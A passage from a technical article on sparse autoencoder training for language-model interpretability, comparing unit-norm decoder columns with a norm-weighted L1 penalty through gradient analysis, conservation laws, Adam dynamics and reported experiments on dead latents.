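as long as both stay above zero. At $\lambda = 5$ and $\rho = 0.5$ that is about 1.67 instead of 2.5, because each latent makes up some of what the other leaves out. The formula involves directions and not lengths, so again the schemes agree. The one-latent figure is a guide to the size of the effect, and measurements on trained SAEs need not match it.

In its April 2024 notes, Anthropic still listed shrinkage with the new penalty as something to improve, and suggested that further training afterwards might help.

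### Weight decay breaks the equality

Weight decay pulls all weights towards zero during training. Its simplest form adds the squared size of the weights to the loss. Write $\bar{w}_i$ for a latent's encoder weights and bias taken together as one vector, and let the added term for each latent be

$$\mu\,\big(\|\bar{w}_i\|_2^2 + \|d_i\|_2^2\big)$$

Rescaling changes this term, so the loss now depends on how a latent's size is split between its encoder and decoder vectors. If their lengths are free, the term is smallest when they are equal. It is then $2\mu e_i$, where $e_i = \|\bar{w}_i\|_2\,\|d_i\|_2$ is the encoder vector's length after the decoder column is rescaled to unit norm. The unit-norm constraint fixes the split, and the term is $\mu(e_i^2 + 1)$.

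The constant $\mu$ has no effect on training. What remains is a penalty proportional to $e_i$ in one scheme and to its square in the other:

| Encoder length after conversion, $e_i$ | Free lengths | Unit columns, without the constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $0.2\mu$ | $0.01\mu$ |
| 1 | $2\mu$ | $\mu$ |
| 2 | $4\mu$ | $4\mu$ |
| 3 | $6\mu$ | $9\mu$ |

A latent with a very small encoder vector is subject to twenty times as much decay with free lengths as under the unit-norm constraint, and the decay doesn't weaken as the latent shrinks. Free lengths combined with weight decay should therefore remove weak latents more readily. Under the unit-norm constraint, the decoder's contribution to the weight decay term is constant, so the term regularises only the encoder, as *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* notes.

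Anthropic trained its 2024 SAEs without weight decay, so the two schemes have the same minima under that recipe. Adding weight decay to both would make their objectives different.

Decay on the decoder alone, combined with the plain L1 penalty, is the remedy for the scale loophole that Lu and colleagues write into their loss. It does not reproduce either of Anthropic's objectives. Let $A$ be a latent's average contribution to the reconstruction and $\ell$ the length of its column. Its average activation is $A/\ell$, so the two terms together cost $\lambda A/\ell + \mu\ell^2$. The cheapest length satisfies $\ell^3 = \lambda A/2\mu$, and at that length the cost is

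$$3\mu\left(\frac{\lambda A}{2\mu}\right)^{2/3}$$

Doubling a latent's average contribution multiplies the penalty under decoder decay by about 1.59 but doubles the norm-weighted penalty. Decoder decay thus favours using fewer latents that each contribute more on average.

### What each gradient does

Leave weight decay aside again. For one input, let $r = x - \hat{x}$ be what the reconstruction still misses, $\ell_i$ the length of column $i$ and $u_i = d_i/\ell_i$ its direction. The gradient of the norm-weighted loss with respect to an activation is

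$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial f_i} = \ell_i\,\big(\lambda - 2\,r \cdot u_i\big)$$

Under the unit-norm constraint the expression is the same with $\ell_i = 1$.

The weighting alone does not protect weak latents from the penalty, because a short decoder column shrinks the reconstruction gradient by the same factor as the penalty gradient. At $\lambda = 5$, the penalty gradient is 5 for a unit column and 0.5 for a column of length 0.1. If the missing part of the input has size 2 along the column, the total gradients are $5 - 4 = 1$ and $0.5 - 0.4 = 0.1$. Both are positive, so gradient descent lowers both activations. If the missing part has size 3, both gradients are negative and both activations rise. The break-even size is $\lambda/2$ whatever the column's length.

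The gradient with respect to the column has two parts:

$$\nabla_{d_i}\mathcal{L} = -2 f_i\,r + \lambda f_i\,u_i$$

The second part comes from the penalty and points along the column, so it can shorten the column but not turn it. Only the component of $r$ perpendicular to the column can turn it. The gradient projection in the 2023 procedure keeps this same component, so the sparsity penalty does not directly rotate a column in either scheme. It affects directions indirectly, by changing the activations and therefore the reconstruction error.

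A decoder column's length affects how fast it turns. If a column is a tenth as long and its encoder is ten times as large to match, the activation is ten times as large, and so is the gradient perpendicular to the column. The same perpendicular movement also turns the shorter column through ten times the angle. Under gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps), the shorter column therefore turns a hundred times as fast.

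Wang (2026) proves the general rule in *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*. If rescaling makes a ReLU unit's outgoing vector $\rho$ times as long, that vector turns $1/\rho^2$ times as fast, and the incoming vector, including its bias, turns $\rho^2$ times as fast. Wang states the rule for losses that depend only on a network's outputs. The norm-weighted loss also depends on the decoder's column lengths, but the proof applies to it too because it uses only the loss's invariance to rescaling.

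This is one way column length could affect whether latents die. A latent dies when its encoder vector and bias change until the input to ReLU is negative on all the data. With a column of length 0.1, the combined direction of the encoder vector and bias turns a hundred times more slowly than in the equivalent unit-column SAE, while the decoder column turns a hundred times faster. Under gradient flow, a weak latent's short decoder column could therefore turn to a new direction before the latent died. This is an inference from the turning speeds, and it may not hold in real SAE training, which uses Adam.

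### A quantity that gradient flow conserves

In the free-length scheme, the starting weights and the optimiser determine the column lengths, not the loss. Terin (2026), in *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks*, points out that gradient methods do not single out one member of a family of equivalent networks, so the sizes of neighbouring layers can drift far apart while the network computes the same function.

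Under gradient flow the drift obeys a strict rule. Rescaling by $c$ leaves the loss unchanged, so its derivative with respect to $c$ is zero. Taking that derivative at $c = 1$ gives

$$\bar{w}_i \cdot \nabla_{\bar{w}_i}\mathcal{L} - d_i \cdot \nabla_{d_i}\mathcal{L} = 0$$

Gradient flow moves each weight at a speed equal to minus its gradient, and therefore

$$\frac{d}{dt}\Big(\|w_i\|_2^2 + b_i^2 - \|d_i\|_2^2\Big) = -2\,\bar{w}_i \cdot \nabla_{\bar{w}_i}\mathcal{L} + 2\,d_i \cdot \nabla_{d_i}\mathcal{L} = 0$$

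For each latent, the squared encoder norm plus the squared bias minus the squared length of the decoder column keeps its starting value. *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (Du, Hu and Lee, 2018) proved a law of this kind for the incoming and outgoing weights of every neuron in a ReLU network. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) derived it from the symmetry as shown here, with the bias included.

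Anthropic's starting weights make the conserved quantity zero, because each encoder vector equals its decoder column and every bias is zero. Under gradient flow, every latent would stay balanced, and the length of a decoder column would carry no information beyond the size of its encoder. Changing $\lambda$ during training would preserve this balance, because the invariance holds at each value of $\lambda$. Clipping the gradient norm would also preserve it, because clipping multiplies the whole gradient by one number.

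The one-latent example shows what this implies. With the shared offset held at zero, the best solution has encoder length $1/\ell$ and bias $-\lambda/2\ell$. Balance then requires

$$\ell^4 = 1 + \frac{\lambda^2}{4}$$

At $\lambda = 5$ the column would settle at a length of about 1.64, whether it began at 0.05 or at 1.

Under a plain L1 penalty with no constraint on decoder norm, the same calculation leaves an extra term, and the balance falls at the rate $2\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[f_i]$. The scale loophole therefore acts gradually during training, with norm shifting steadily from the encoder to the decoder as long as the latent fires.

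Ordinary training follows the law only approximately. Each finite step of gradient descent changes the balance by the square of the learning rate times the difference between the two squared gradients, and weight decay makes any initial imbalance fade exponentially. Kunin and colleagues derived a formula that includes both effects and found that it matched the training of the image classifier VGG-16 almost perfectly. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) finds that choosing training batches at random drives the two sides towards a particular balance, whereas full-batch gradient descent would preserve their difference.

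### Equivalent starting points can lead to different features

Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026) note in *Path-conditioned training* that gradient flow generally takes different trajectories from starting points that differ only by rescaling. Two SAEs that compute the same function at the start of training can therefore diverge as they train.

Wang shows that the relative scale of input and output weights can affect how neurons divide the work of computing the same function. Wang trained two networks, each with eight ReLU neurons and a single output, to imitate one target neuron. In both networks, all eight neurons began with the same direction and each made an eighth of the total contribution. In the first, the neurons also had the same relative scale of input and output weights, and they all turned towards the target and kept contributing equally. In the second, one neuron had a larger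 output weight and smaller input weights, and the other seven had the opposite. That one neuron learned the target, and the contributions of the other seven went to zero.

Wang proves the result for gradient flow when the imbalance is large enough, and for gradient descent with small steps. In another experiment, eight neurons in ten dimensions learned two targets. Moving the favourable scales from neurons 1 and 4 to neurons 2 and 3 changed which neurons learned the targets in all 20 random seeds at every imbalance tested.

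The parallel in an SAE would be eight identical latents that each supply an eighth of a contribution, compared with one latent that supplies all of it. The reconstruction and the norm-weighted penalty are the same in both cases, since the eight eighths add up to one, so the training loss is the same even though the first dictionary wastes seven latents on duplicates. Only L0 differs, at 8 for the first dictionary and 1 for the second.

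Wang's networks had no sparsity penalty, though, and the effect came from giving neurons very unequal scales. Anthropic's initialisation gives every latent the same column length and a balance of zero, so differences between latents would have to develop during training.

### Adam follows different rules

Adam breaks the conservation law even when its steps are tiny, because it divides each coordinate's step by a running estimate of the size of that coordinate's gradient. A single step shows this. Suppose the encoder vector is $(1, 0)$ with no bias and the column is $(0.6, 0.8)$. Both have length one, so the balance is zero. Suppose also that their gradients are $(-1, 1)$ and $(-1, -0.5)$. These satisfy the identity above, since each has an inner product of $-1$ with its own vector.

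| Optimiser, step size 0.1 | New encoder | New column | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1.1, −0.1) | (0.7, 0.85) | 0.0075 |
| Adam's first step | (1.1, −0.1) | (0.7, 0.9) | −0.08 |

Reducing the step size from 0.1 to 0.01 shrinks gradient descent's error per step a hundredfold, but Adam's only tenfold. The smaller steps also mean that a run needs ten times as many of them to travel the same distance. As the step size shrinks, the total error therefore approaches zero for gradient descent but not for Adam.

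Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, looked for a replacement conservation law. They simplified Adam by removing its averaging, so that every coordinate moves at the same speed in a direction set by the sign of its gradient. For two-layer linear networks, they found no conserved quantity computationally except in the case with one input, one hidden unit and one output, where the difference between the absolute values of the two weights stays fixed. A ReLU SAE with a sparsity penalty is a different network, and there appears to be no published analysis of its rescaling symmetry under Adam. But the linear result gives no reason to expect column lengths to stay tied to encoder lengths under Adam.

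*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) studied a related problem, in which rotating two weight matrices together leaves a model's output unchanged. Copies of a transformer that differed only by such a rotation behaved identically under gradient descent. Under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the products of their attention matrices differed by 56%. With rescaling, unlike rotation, even gradient descent treats equivalent starting points differently. Singh's experiment is evidence that under Adam, too, a choice with no effect on the initial loss can change the trained model.

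### How far one Adam step turns a column

Adam largely cancels the effect of column length on the size of the gradient, but not its effect on the angle. Take a learning rate of 0.00005, Anthropic's default, and a model with activation vectors of 4,096 dimensions. If every coordinate moves by the full learning rate, the step has length

$$0.00005 \times \sqrt{4096} = 0.0032$$

If the step is at right angles to the column, a column of length 1 turns by about 0.003 radians (0.18 degrees) and a column of length 0.1 turns by about 0.03 radians (1.8 degrees). At these rates, the short column could turn through a right angle in about 50 steps, while the unit column would need about 490.

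This could explain the benefit that Anthropic attributes to free lengths. A latent with a short decoder column can change direction quickly, and it contributes little unless its activations are large. If it finds a useful direction, its column can grow, which makes the direction steadier. Under the unit-norm constraint, a weak latent's column turns no faster than a strong one's. Nobody has shown that this is why fewer latents die, and there are reasons to doubt that it explains much.

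The advantage may not last. A column that grew by 0.0032 per step would go from length 0.1 to length 1 in about 280 of the 200,000 steps in a default run. Fast turning would then matter only at the beginning, when the penalty coefficient is still close to zero, unless some columns stay short or shrink again later.

In Anthropic's recipe, each latent's encoder vector also starts at length 0.1, so its direction can change just as quickly as the decoder's. That may help the latent learn to detect a pattern, but it could also leave the latent unable to fire on any input.

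The full-rate figures are also overestimates, because noisy gradients partly cancel in Adam's average and make the steps smaller. Rare latents move even less. A latent that fires on one token in 100,000 receives a gradient in only about 4% of batches of 4,096 tokens. Even if those gradients all agree, Adam moves the latent's column at about a fifth of the full rate on average, because Adam divides by a running estimate of gradient size that falls only with the square root of the firing rate. This slows unit columns and short columns alike, so the tenfold ratio between them remains.

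Decoder columns can also turn quickly when their lengths are fixed. Multiplying the decoder's learning rate by ten would turn a unit column through the same angle as a column of length 0.1 at the original rate. The role of turning speed could be tested by training two sets of SAEs with every other setting fixed. The first would use unit columns and the faster decoder learning rate, and the second would use the norm-weighted penalty and columns that start at length one. If turning speed is the cause, the first set should have fewer dead latents than ordinary unit-norm SAEs, and the second should lose much of the advantage of starting short.

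## Controlled comparisons of the two schemes

Nobody appears to have published a test in which two plain ReLU SAEs differ only in their decoder rule. In the closest experiment, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) trained two versions of the Gated SAE on the same language model. One had unit-length decoder columns and a plain L1 penalty, and the other had columns of any length and the norm-weighted penalty. The two versions had a similar trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction quality, and the norm-weighted version did not need resampling.

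### The Gated loss

In a plain SAE, one number per latent determines both whether the latent is active and how strongly. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, introduces the Gated SAE, whose encoder computes two numbers per latent, a gate value $\pi_i$ and a magnitude $m_i$. The activation $f_i$ equals $m_i$ when $\pi_i$ is positive and zero otherwise. The sparsity penalty applies only to the gate values, so that it no longer shrinks the activations. Both numbers come from the same encoder direction, and a trained scaling factor sets the length of the magnitude's encoder vector relative to the gate's.

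The switch between off and on is a sudden jump, so no gradient passes through it to the gate. The loss therefore has an extra term to train the gate. With $g_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_i)$, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}(f)\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i g_i + \|x - \hat{x}_{\text{frozen}}(g)\|_2^2$$

The last term, the auxiliary term, measures how well the gate values would reconstruct the input if used as activations. In the online discussion of Rajamanoharan and colleagues' work, co-author Rohin Shah explained that without this term only the penalty would train the gate, and switching every latent off would minimize that penalty.

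"Frozen" means that the decoder helps compute the auxiliary term but gets no gradient from it. The penalty shrinks the gate values, and the freeze stops the decoder from adapting to this shrinkage. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues removed the freeze on a one-layer model, reconstruction got worse at a given L0. Their decoder columns had length one throughout.

### Two versions on Gemma 2 9B

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared the penalties on Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight language model with about nine billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream (the running total that every layer reads from and adds to) after layers 9, 20 and 31. At each of these nine places, they used several values of $\lambda$ to get a curve of reconstruction quality against L0. Each SAE had roughly 131,000 latents and was trained on 8 billion tokens. They measured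 quality mainly by the rise in the language model's prediction loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the real activations.

The two Gated versions differed in these settings:

| Setting | Plain L1 | Norm-weighted L1 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the gate values | $\lambda\sum_i g_i$ | $\lambda\sum_i g_i\,\lVert d_i\rVert_2$ |
| Decoder columns | Length one throughout | Any length; start at 0.1 |
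| Dead latents | Resampled | No resampling |
| Decoder in the auxiliary term | Frozen | Trained |

The rest of the recipe was the same for both versions, including the learning rate, the batch size of 4,096, the pre-encoder bias and the scaling of the data. Both initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and raised $\lambda$ from zero over the first 10,000 steps. This makes the test much more informative than a comparison of Anthropic's 2023 and 2024 recipes, because Anthropic introduced the transposed initialization and the gradual rise in $\lambda$ at the same time as the new penalty.

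Rajamanoharan and colleagues judged the two schemes' trade-offs between sparsity and fidelity to be similar. This is expected because the two objectives have the same minima, although with the frozen decoder, the plain L1 version does not strictly follow the gradient of its own loss.

The two schemes differed more in their number of dead latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it fired on fewer than one token in ten million, which meant at most once in their sample of about 10.2 million tokens. At layer 20 of the residual stream, around 40% of latents in the plain L1 version were dead, or about 52,000 in each dictionary, even though this was the only design in the study that used resampling. With the norm-weighted penalty, Rajamanoharan and colleagues no longer needed resampling to avoid dead latents.

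Before these results came out, Senthooran Rajamanoharan had given a slightly less favourable account in an online comment. He called the new penalty a "marginal hit" to the trade-off curve compared with the original Gated loss and resampling, when both setups used the transposed initialisation and the gradual rise in $\lambda$. Those two changes helped under either penalty, so some of the improvement from adopting Anthropic's whole 2024 recipe would come from settings that work just as well with unit-length columns.

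He saw simplicity as the new penalty's advantage. Without the length constraint and resampling, training an SAE is like training any other neural network. Resampling also complicates tuning. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that it raised both L0 and reconstruction quality, which made it hard to compare settings across runs.

### Why freezing the decoder in one place fails

The norm-weighted version could not keep the original freeze, which applied to the decoder only in the auxiliary term. Rajamanoharan reported that it worked either to let the auxiliary term train the decoder or to also freeze the column lengths in the penalty. These options performed about equally, and both were clearly better than the original freeze.

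One latent is enough to see why. Let the input have size $s$ along a column of length $\ell$, with gate value $g$ and magnitude $m$. The best magnitude reconstructs the input exactly, so $m\ell = s$. The best gate value falls short by the usual amount, so $g\ell = s - \lambda/2$. At these values, the gradient of each term with respect to the column's length is

| Term | Gradient | Effect on the column |
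|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | $0$ | None |
| Norm-weighted penalty | $\lambda g$ | Shortens it |
| Auxiliary term, if it trains the decoder | $-2g(s - g\ell) = -\lambda g$ | Lengthens it |

If the auxiliary term trains the decoder, the last two gradients cancel and the column's length is stable. If the auxiliary term does not train the decoder and the penalty treats the length as fixed, neither gradient reaches the column. But if only the auxiliary term's gradient is blocked, nothing opposes the penalty's gradient and the column keeps shrinking. With $s = 10$ and $\lambda = 5$, the penalty's gradient has magnitude 37.5 when the column has length 1 and 375 when it has length 0.1, because the gate value has grown tenfold to compensate. The shrinking therefore speeds up, but it never lowers the loss, since the encoder grows to match.

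In June 2024, Anthropic combined Gated SAEs with decoder columns of unconstrained length. With the auxiliary decoder frozen, the columns kept shrinking, the factor that scales up the magnitudes kept rising, and performance suffered. Training the decoder on the auxiliary term fixed the problem. The reason for the loss in performance is less certain, but each Adam step changes the direction of a very short column by a large angle, so the directions may never have settled.

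### How far the Gemma result goes

The change to the freeze could have put the norm-weighted version at a disadvantage, because its decoder was now trained on the auxiliary term, which had made unit-norm Gated SAEs worse. The "marginal hit" may have come from losing the freeze rather than from the decoder rule. But Rajamanoharan commented that freezing the decoder in both places did about as well, so the disadvantage was probably small.

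The result on dead latents is harder to interpret, because one version used resampling and the other didn't. The study did not include a unit-norm version without resampling, which would have shown how many latents die when the other settings are up to date. It did include JumpReLU SAEs with unit-length columns, transposed initialization, a gradual rise in $\lambda$ and no resampling, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues found few dead latents in them. So unit-length columns alone are not enough to kill many latents. However, the JumpReLU penalty counts active latents instead of adding up their activations, so the combination of unit-length columns and an L1 penalty could still be the cause. Another possibility is that resampling worked badly at layer 20.

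Earlier experience at DeepMind also suggests that 40% at a single layer is weak evidence about the decoder rule, because the share of dead latents varied widely under one rule. Rajamanoharan and colleagues described the death of latents as unpredictable, with few patterns across runs. On the residual stream of Pythia-2.8B, a smaller open model, so many latents died in early runs that the team cut the dictionary to a quarter of its usual size. Yet co-author Arthur Conmy mentioned in the discussion of that work that he had trained SAEs with 524,000 latents on the same model's MLP activations, with less than 5% dead. He presumably used unit-length columns, as the team did at the time.

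A result for Gated SAEs may not carry over to plain ones. In a Gated SAE the penalty acts only on the gate, but in a plain ReLU SAE it also shrinks the activations that the decoder uses. If the decoder rule affects how training responds to this shrinkage, the Gated experiment would understate the difference between the schemes.

### A constraint against no remedy

Other experiments show large benefits from unit-length decoder columns, but they compare against a model that can lower its sparsity penalty by shrinking its activations and enlarging its decoder columns to compensate. These results support preventing that rescaling, but they provide little evidence about Anthropic's choice between a unit-norm constraint and a norm-weighted penalty, since both prevent it.

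Jiang and de la Iglesia's comparison, using their sparse coding variational autoencoder, is the cleanest of these. They proposed three changes to the model: a weaker penalty, a deeper encoder and unit-length decoder columns. To isolate the effect of the last change, they trained two models with the weaker penalty and deeper encoder, and constrained the columns in only one. On image patches, the constraint left far fewer latents unused and lowered the mean squared error by 12%, from 0.00875 to 0.00769. The difference was greater on images of handwritten digits, where all the constrained columns looked like pen strokes, while the unconstrained model had only seven columns of non-negligible length, all of them noisy.

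They counted a latent as active if its raw activation exceeded 0.5. This test can mislead when column lengths are free, because a latent with a long column can contribute a lot even when its activation is below the threshold. The count is sound here because the inactive latents also had extremely short columns and contributed almost nothing.

The unconstrained model's decoder norms could vary, but its sparsity penalty ignored them. The comparison did not test Anthropic's newer scheme because it did not include a third model with unconstrained norms and a penalty on activations scaled by those norms.

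The benefit may also depend on random sampling, which ordinary SAEs don't use. During training, a variational autoencoder samples each activation from a distribution that its encoder outputs, and the penalty is zero when that distribution equals the fixed reference distribution. A latent can therefore avoid the penalty by producing noise unrelated to the input, and the decoder can remove that noise by shrinking the latent's column toward zero. That would account for the very short columns. A unit-length column can't shrink, so the noise would reach the reconstruction, and training would push the latent to carry information instead. In an ordinary SAE, an unused latent can output zero, so there is no noise to remove. If this explanation is right, much of the gain in active latents would not carry over to language model SAEs.

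*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (March 2026) examines whether SAEs trained from different random weights learn the same latents. It mainly studies a penalty on the size of the weights, but one experiment also varied the decoder. That experiment used ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty and 1,568 latents, trained from three random starts on images of handwritten digits. A decoder column had a close match if its cosine similarity with some column from another run exceeded 0.7. A latent counted as shared only if its encoder vector and decoder column both matched those of the same latent in the other run.

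| Penalty on squared weights | Starting weights and decoder | Columns with a close match | Live latents shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Separate start, free columns | 3.6% | 0% |
| No | Transposed start, unit columns | 48.3% | 1.7% |
| Yes | Separate start, free columns | 7.4% | 2.9% |
| Yes | Transposed start, unit columns | 42.9% | 22.5% |

SAEs with unit-length decoder columns agreed much better between runs, but they always used the transposed initialization as well. That initialization could easily account for much of the gain on the stricter test, because it starts training with each encoder vector aligned with its own decoder column. Without the weight penalty, SAEs with unconstrained columns could also lower their L1 penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening the columns to compensate. The weight penalty prevents this but favours different solutions from the norm-weighted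 L1 penalty.

The same study found that its weight penalty roughly doubled the success rate of steering, from 57 of 900 samples (6.3%) to 72 of 555 (13.0%). Steering means adding a latent's decoder column to the model's activations to change what the model writes, and a language model judged whether the text had moved towards the latent's supposed concept. Decoder normalisation cannot explain the rise, because all the SAEs, which were TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-70M, had unit-length columns. The weight penalty also cut the number of live latents from 16,384 to 1,699, and the comparison included only latents for which a language model could produce a valid explanation. The authors suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary.

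Unit-length columns make a steering experiment like this easier to interpret. The study always added five times the column, so every intervention had the same size. With free lengths, the same coefficient would give a push of 0.5 for a column of length 0.1 and 10 for a column of length 2. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that equal coefficients in two dictionaries may not be equal interventions, and recommend that comparisons record the decoder norms. Anthropic's conversion to unit-length columns removes this problem.

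### Gated against TopK in June 2024

Anthropic's June 2024 study compared standard SAEs with Gated SAEs, which had unconstrained decoder column norms, and TopK SAEs, which had constrained ones. The Gated and TopK SAEs were both initialized with encoder and decoder weights that were transposes of each other. They reconstructed activations about equally well at a given L0, and clearly better than the standard SAEs. Because Gated and TopK SAEs also differ in architecture, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the decoder constraint.

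But the designs differed in how they enforced sparsity as well as in their decoder rules. A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty that it could lower by shrinking activations and lengthening decoder vectors, so it doesn't need a rule to prevent this. Its equal performance could mean that the decoder rule doesn't matter, or that a better method of enforcing sparsity made up for a worse decoder rule in one of the designs. Anthropic had also spent less effort tuning the two newer designs than the standard SAE.

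The effects of design were large enough to hide a modest effect of column length. A Gated SAE with an L0 of 37 had 4,998 latents that fired on more than one input in a thousand, compared with 360 in a standard SAE with an L0 of 38. At a cut-off of one input in a hundred, the Gated SAE had 8 such latents and the standard SAE had 13, while a TopK SAE with an L0 of 20 had 54. Two dictionaries with nearly the same L0 can therefore spread their activity very differently, and none of that difference can be attributed to the decoder rule if the comparison also changes the design.

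### Ratings of interpretability

Ratings by people or language models might reveal any difference in latent quality between the two schemes, even where the trade-off curves agree. The main studies from 2024 do not separate the two penalties.

| Study | What the raters compared | Decoder rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues, Gated SAEs | Gated and standard SAEs | Unit length for both |
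| Anthropic, June 2024 | Standard, Gated and TopK SAEs | Changes with the design |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues, JumpReLU SAEs | Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs | Results for Gated SAEs not split by penalty |

In the study of Gated SAEs, raters scored 342 latents from Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B as 0 (not interpretable), 1 (maybe) or 2 (interpretable). Gated SAEs scored 0.13 higher on average (interval 0 to 0.26), which was not enough to show a real difference. Anthropic's team scored 100 latents without knowing which run they came from and saw no difference between the runs. The team also had a language model explain 200 to 250 latents from each of four runs and predict their activations from the explanations. A Gated and a TopK SAE scored as well as a standard SAE whose reconstruction was far worse.

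The JumpReLU study came closest to having the necessary data, because Rajamanoharan and colleagues had trained Gated SAEs under both penalties. Five raters judged 405 latents, five from each of 81 SAEs, and found the three designs similarly interpretable. A language model then predicted the activations of 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs and did slightly better on JumpReLU latents than on Gated ones. Both evaluations grouped the Gated SAEs together regardless of penalty.

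Splitting the human ratings by penalty would not have helped much, because only 135 of the 405 ratings were of Gated latents. If these were split evenly between the two versions and about half of all latents were interpretable, the difference between the versions would be uncertain by around 17 percentage points either way, so only a very large gap in quality would have shown up. The automated test used many more latents and could have detected a smaller gap.

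### Ablations since 2025

More recent work has not compared the two schemes for plain ReLU SAEs. *PhysSAE* (2026) applies SAEs to neural networks that solve physics equations, using ReLU, an L1 penalty and decoder columns rescaled to length one after every Adam step. It justifies the rescaling on the grounds that scale could otherwise move freely between the encoder, the decoder and the activations. It also tests a smaller dictionary, TopK SAEs and a different kind of input, but keeps the unit-length constraint throughout. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas likewise give this loophole as their only reason for unit-length columns, though it would justify the norm-weighted penalty equally well.

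*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) varies decoder normalisation in an SAE that selects latents by the direction of the input and ignores its length. Normalising the encoder or the decoder made almost no difference as long as a separate step restored the input's length to the reconstruction. With that step, every combination explained between 55.0% and 55.8% of the variance and had no dead latents, whereas about 89% of latents died without it. The runs used only 5 million tokens, and the design has no L1 penalty that the SAE could lower by shrinking activations and scaling up unconstrained decoder columns. The result does show that mismatched scales can kill most latents for reasons unrelated to the decoder constraint.

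Costa and Tolooshams give a theoretical reason to expect the two schemes to learn different directions. They find that training tends to push apart the decoder columns of latents that often fire together, and that this push weakens when columns can have norms below one. Free norms might therefore let related latents keep more similar directions. However, their main derivations assume that each encoder vector points the same way as its decoder column, while both of Anthropic's recipes train the two separately. Their experiments cover TopK, JumpReLU and two related designs, none of which has an L1 penalty, so the prediction is untested for the two schemes here.

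There may be little demand for a controlled comparison of the two schemes. SAELens is a widely used open-source library for training SAEs, and its guide, Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, labels standard L1 and Gated SAEs as legacy designs. It recommends JumpReLU SAEs or BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents across a batch. Its example settings for a standard SAE include a penalty coefficient of 5, a learning rate of 0.00005 and a rise in $\lambda$ over the first 5% of training, all of which match Anthropic's April 2024 defaults, but the example keeps the pre-encoder bias that Anthropic had dropped by then. The guide compares SAE designs but does not compare decoder rules within the standard design.

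## Reports from very large training runs

Anthropic replaced the unit-norm constraint while trying to train dictionaries with millions of latents. Runs of that size are expensive, and no laboratory has published two that differ only in the decoder rule. The published reports contain useful figures on dead latents, but most of those figures have several possible causes.

### Latents that almost never fire

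Under the 2023 recipe, many latents still fired occasionally but weren't useful. When Bricken and colleagues plotted how often each latent fired, the histogram often had two peaks. In one run, the peaks were near one token in 100,000 and one in ten million. They named the group that fired less often the ultralow density cluster. With longer training, more of the latents in this cluster died completely. In very wide dictionaries, the cluster contained most of the latents, which Anthropic described in February 2024 as a barrier to scaling up.

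In Nanda's replication, the rare latents had almost the same encoder vector, but their decoder columns looked random. The shared encoder direction reappeared when he trained from another random seed. On one input, 95% of the rare latents fired together. When he trained an autoencoder to be orthogonal to the shared direction, a new cluster formed around a different one.

Anthropic's February note traced the direction to a small number of the language model's neurons that are weakly active across the whole dataset. Nearly every latent puts weight on these neurons. Useful latents put weight on other neurons too, while the rare ones have almost none elsewhere. Anthropic proposed that a rare latent develops like this:

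1. Its decoder column never finds a useful direction.
2. Whenever the latent fires, the gradient therefore pushes its activation down.
3. Its weights on most neurons shrink towards zero.
4. Its weights on the weakly active neurons grow, because they act as a negative bias.

The last step depends on the pre-encoder bias. Subtracting this shared offset from the input leaves a nearly constant, nonzero value at each weakly active neuron. If that value is −0.1 on every token, an encoder weight of 3 lowers the latent's input to ReLU by 0.3 on every token. Every unwanted latent receives the same constants, so their encoder vectors all end up pointing in the same direction.

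Anthropic concluded that the L1 penalty was switching these latents off before they had learned anything useful. This explanation does not involve the decoder rule.

A rough calculation shows how hard it is for a latent with a random column to survive. Switching a latent on lowers the loss only where the reconstruction falls short of the input by more than $\lambda/2$ along the latent's column, whatever the column's length. With Anthropic's later data scaling and $\lambda = 5$, the threshold is 2.5, while an input's component along a random direction is typically about 1 in size. If these components are normally distributed, about 0.6% of inputs pass the threshold at the start of training. Once other latents explain 65% of the variance, the typical size of the missing component falls to 0.59, and only about one input in 80,000 passes.

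Changing the decoder rule does not lower this threshold. The April 2024 recipe also included a gradual rise in $\lambda$ and the transposed initialisation, which address the problem more directly.

### What the old recipe did at large widths

In April 2024 Anthropic wrote that its 2023 setup, when run with large dictionaries, often had higher loss, many dead latents or "many nearly identical features". This statement is the main public evidence on unit-norm L1 dictionaries with millions of latents, but Anthropic gave no figures for how large the dictionaries were or how often each failure occurred. The widest dictionary in Bricken and colleagues' study had only 131,072 latents.

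The higher loss points to a failure of optimisation. A wide dictionary can match a narrower one by copying its latents and leaving the rest unused, so its best loss cannot be higher. The decoder norm constraint cannot raise the best loss at a given width either, because the two objectives have the same minima. It is unclear which of the old recipe's settings caused training to stop at poor solutions.

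Near-duplicate latents are harder to explain by decoder column length. Neither penalty discourages them, because splitting a contribution between identical latents leaves the total penalty unchanged.

The 2023 resampling routine could have created duplicates by itself. It reinitialises each dead latent using an input drawn from a sample of 819,200. If it draws the same input for two latents, it gives them the same decoder column, encoder vector and bias, and resets the optimiser's stored values for both. The two latents then receive identical gradients, so they stay identical.

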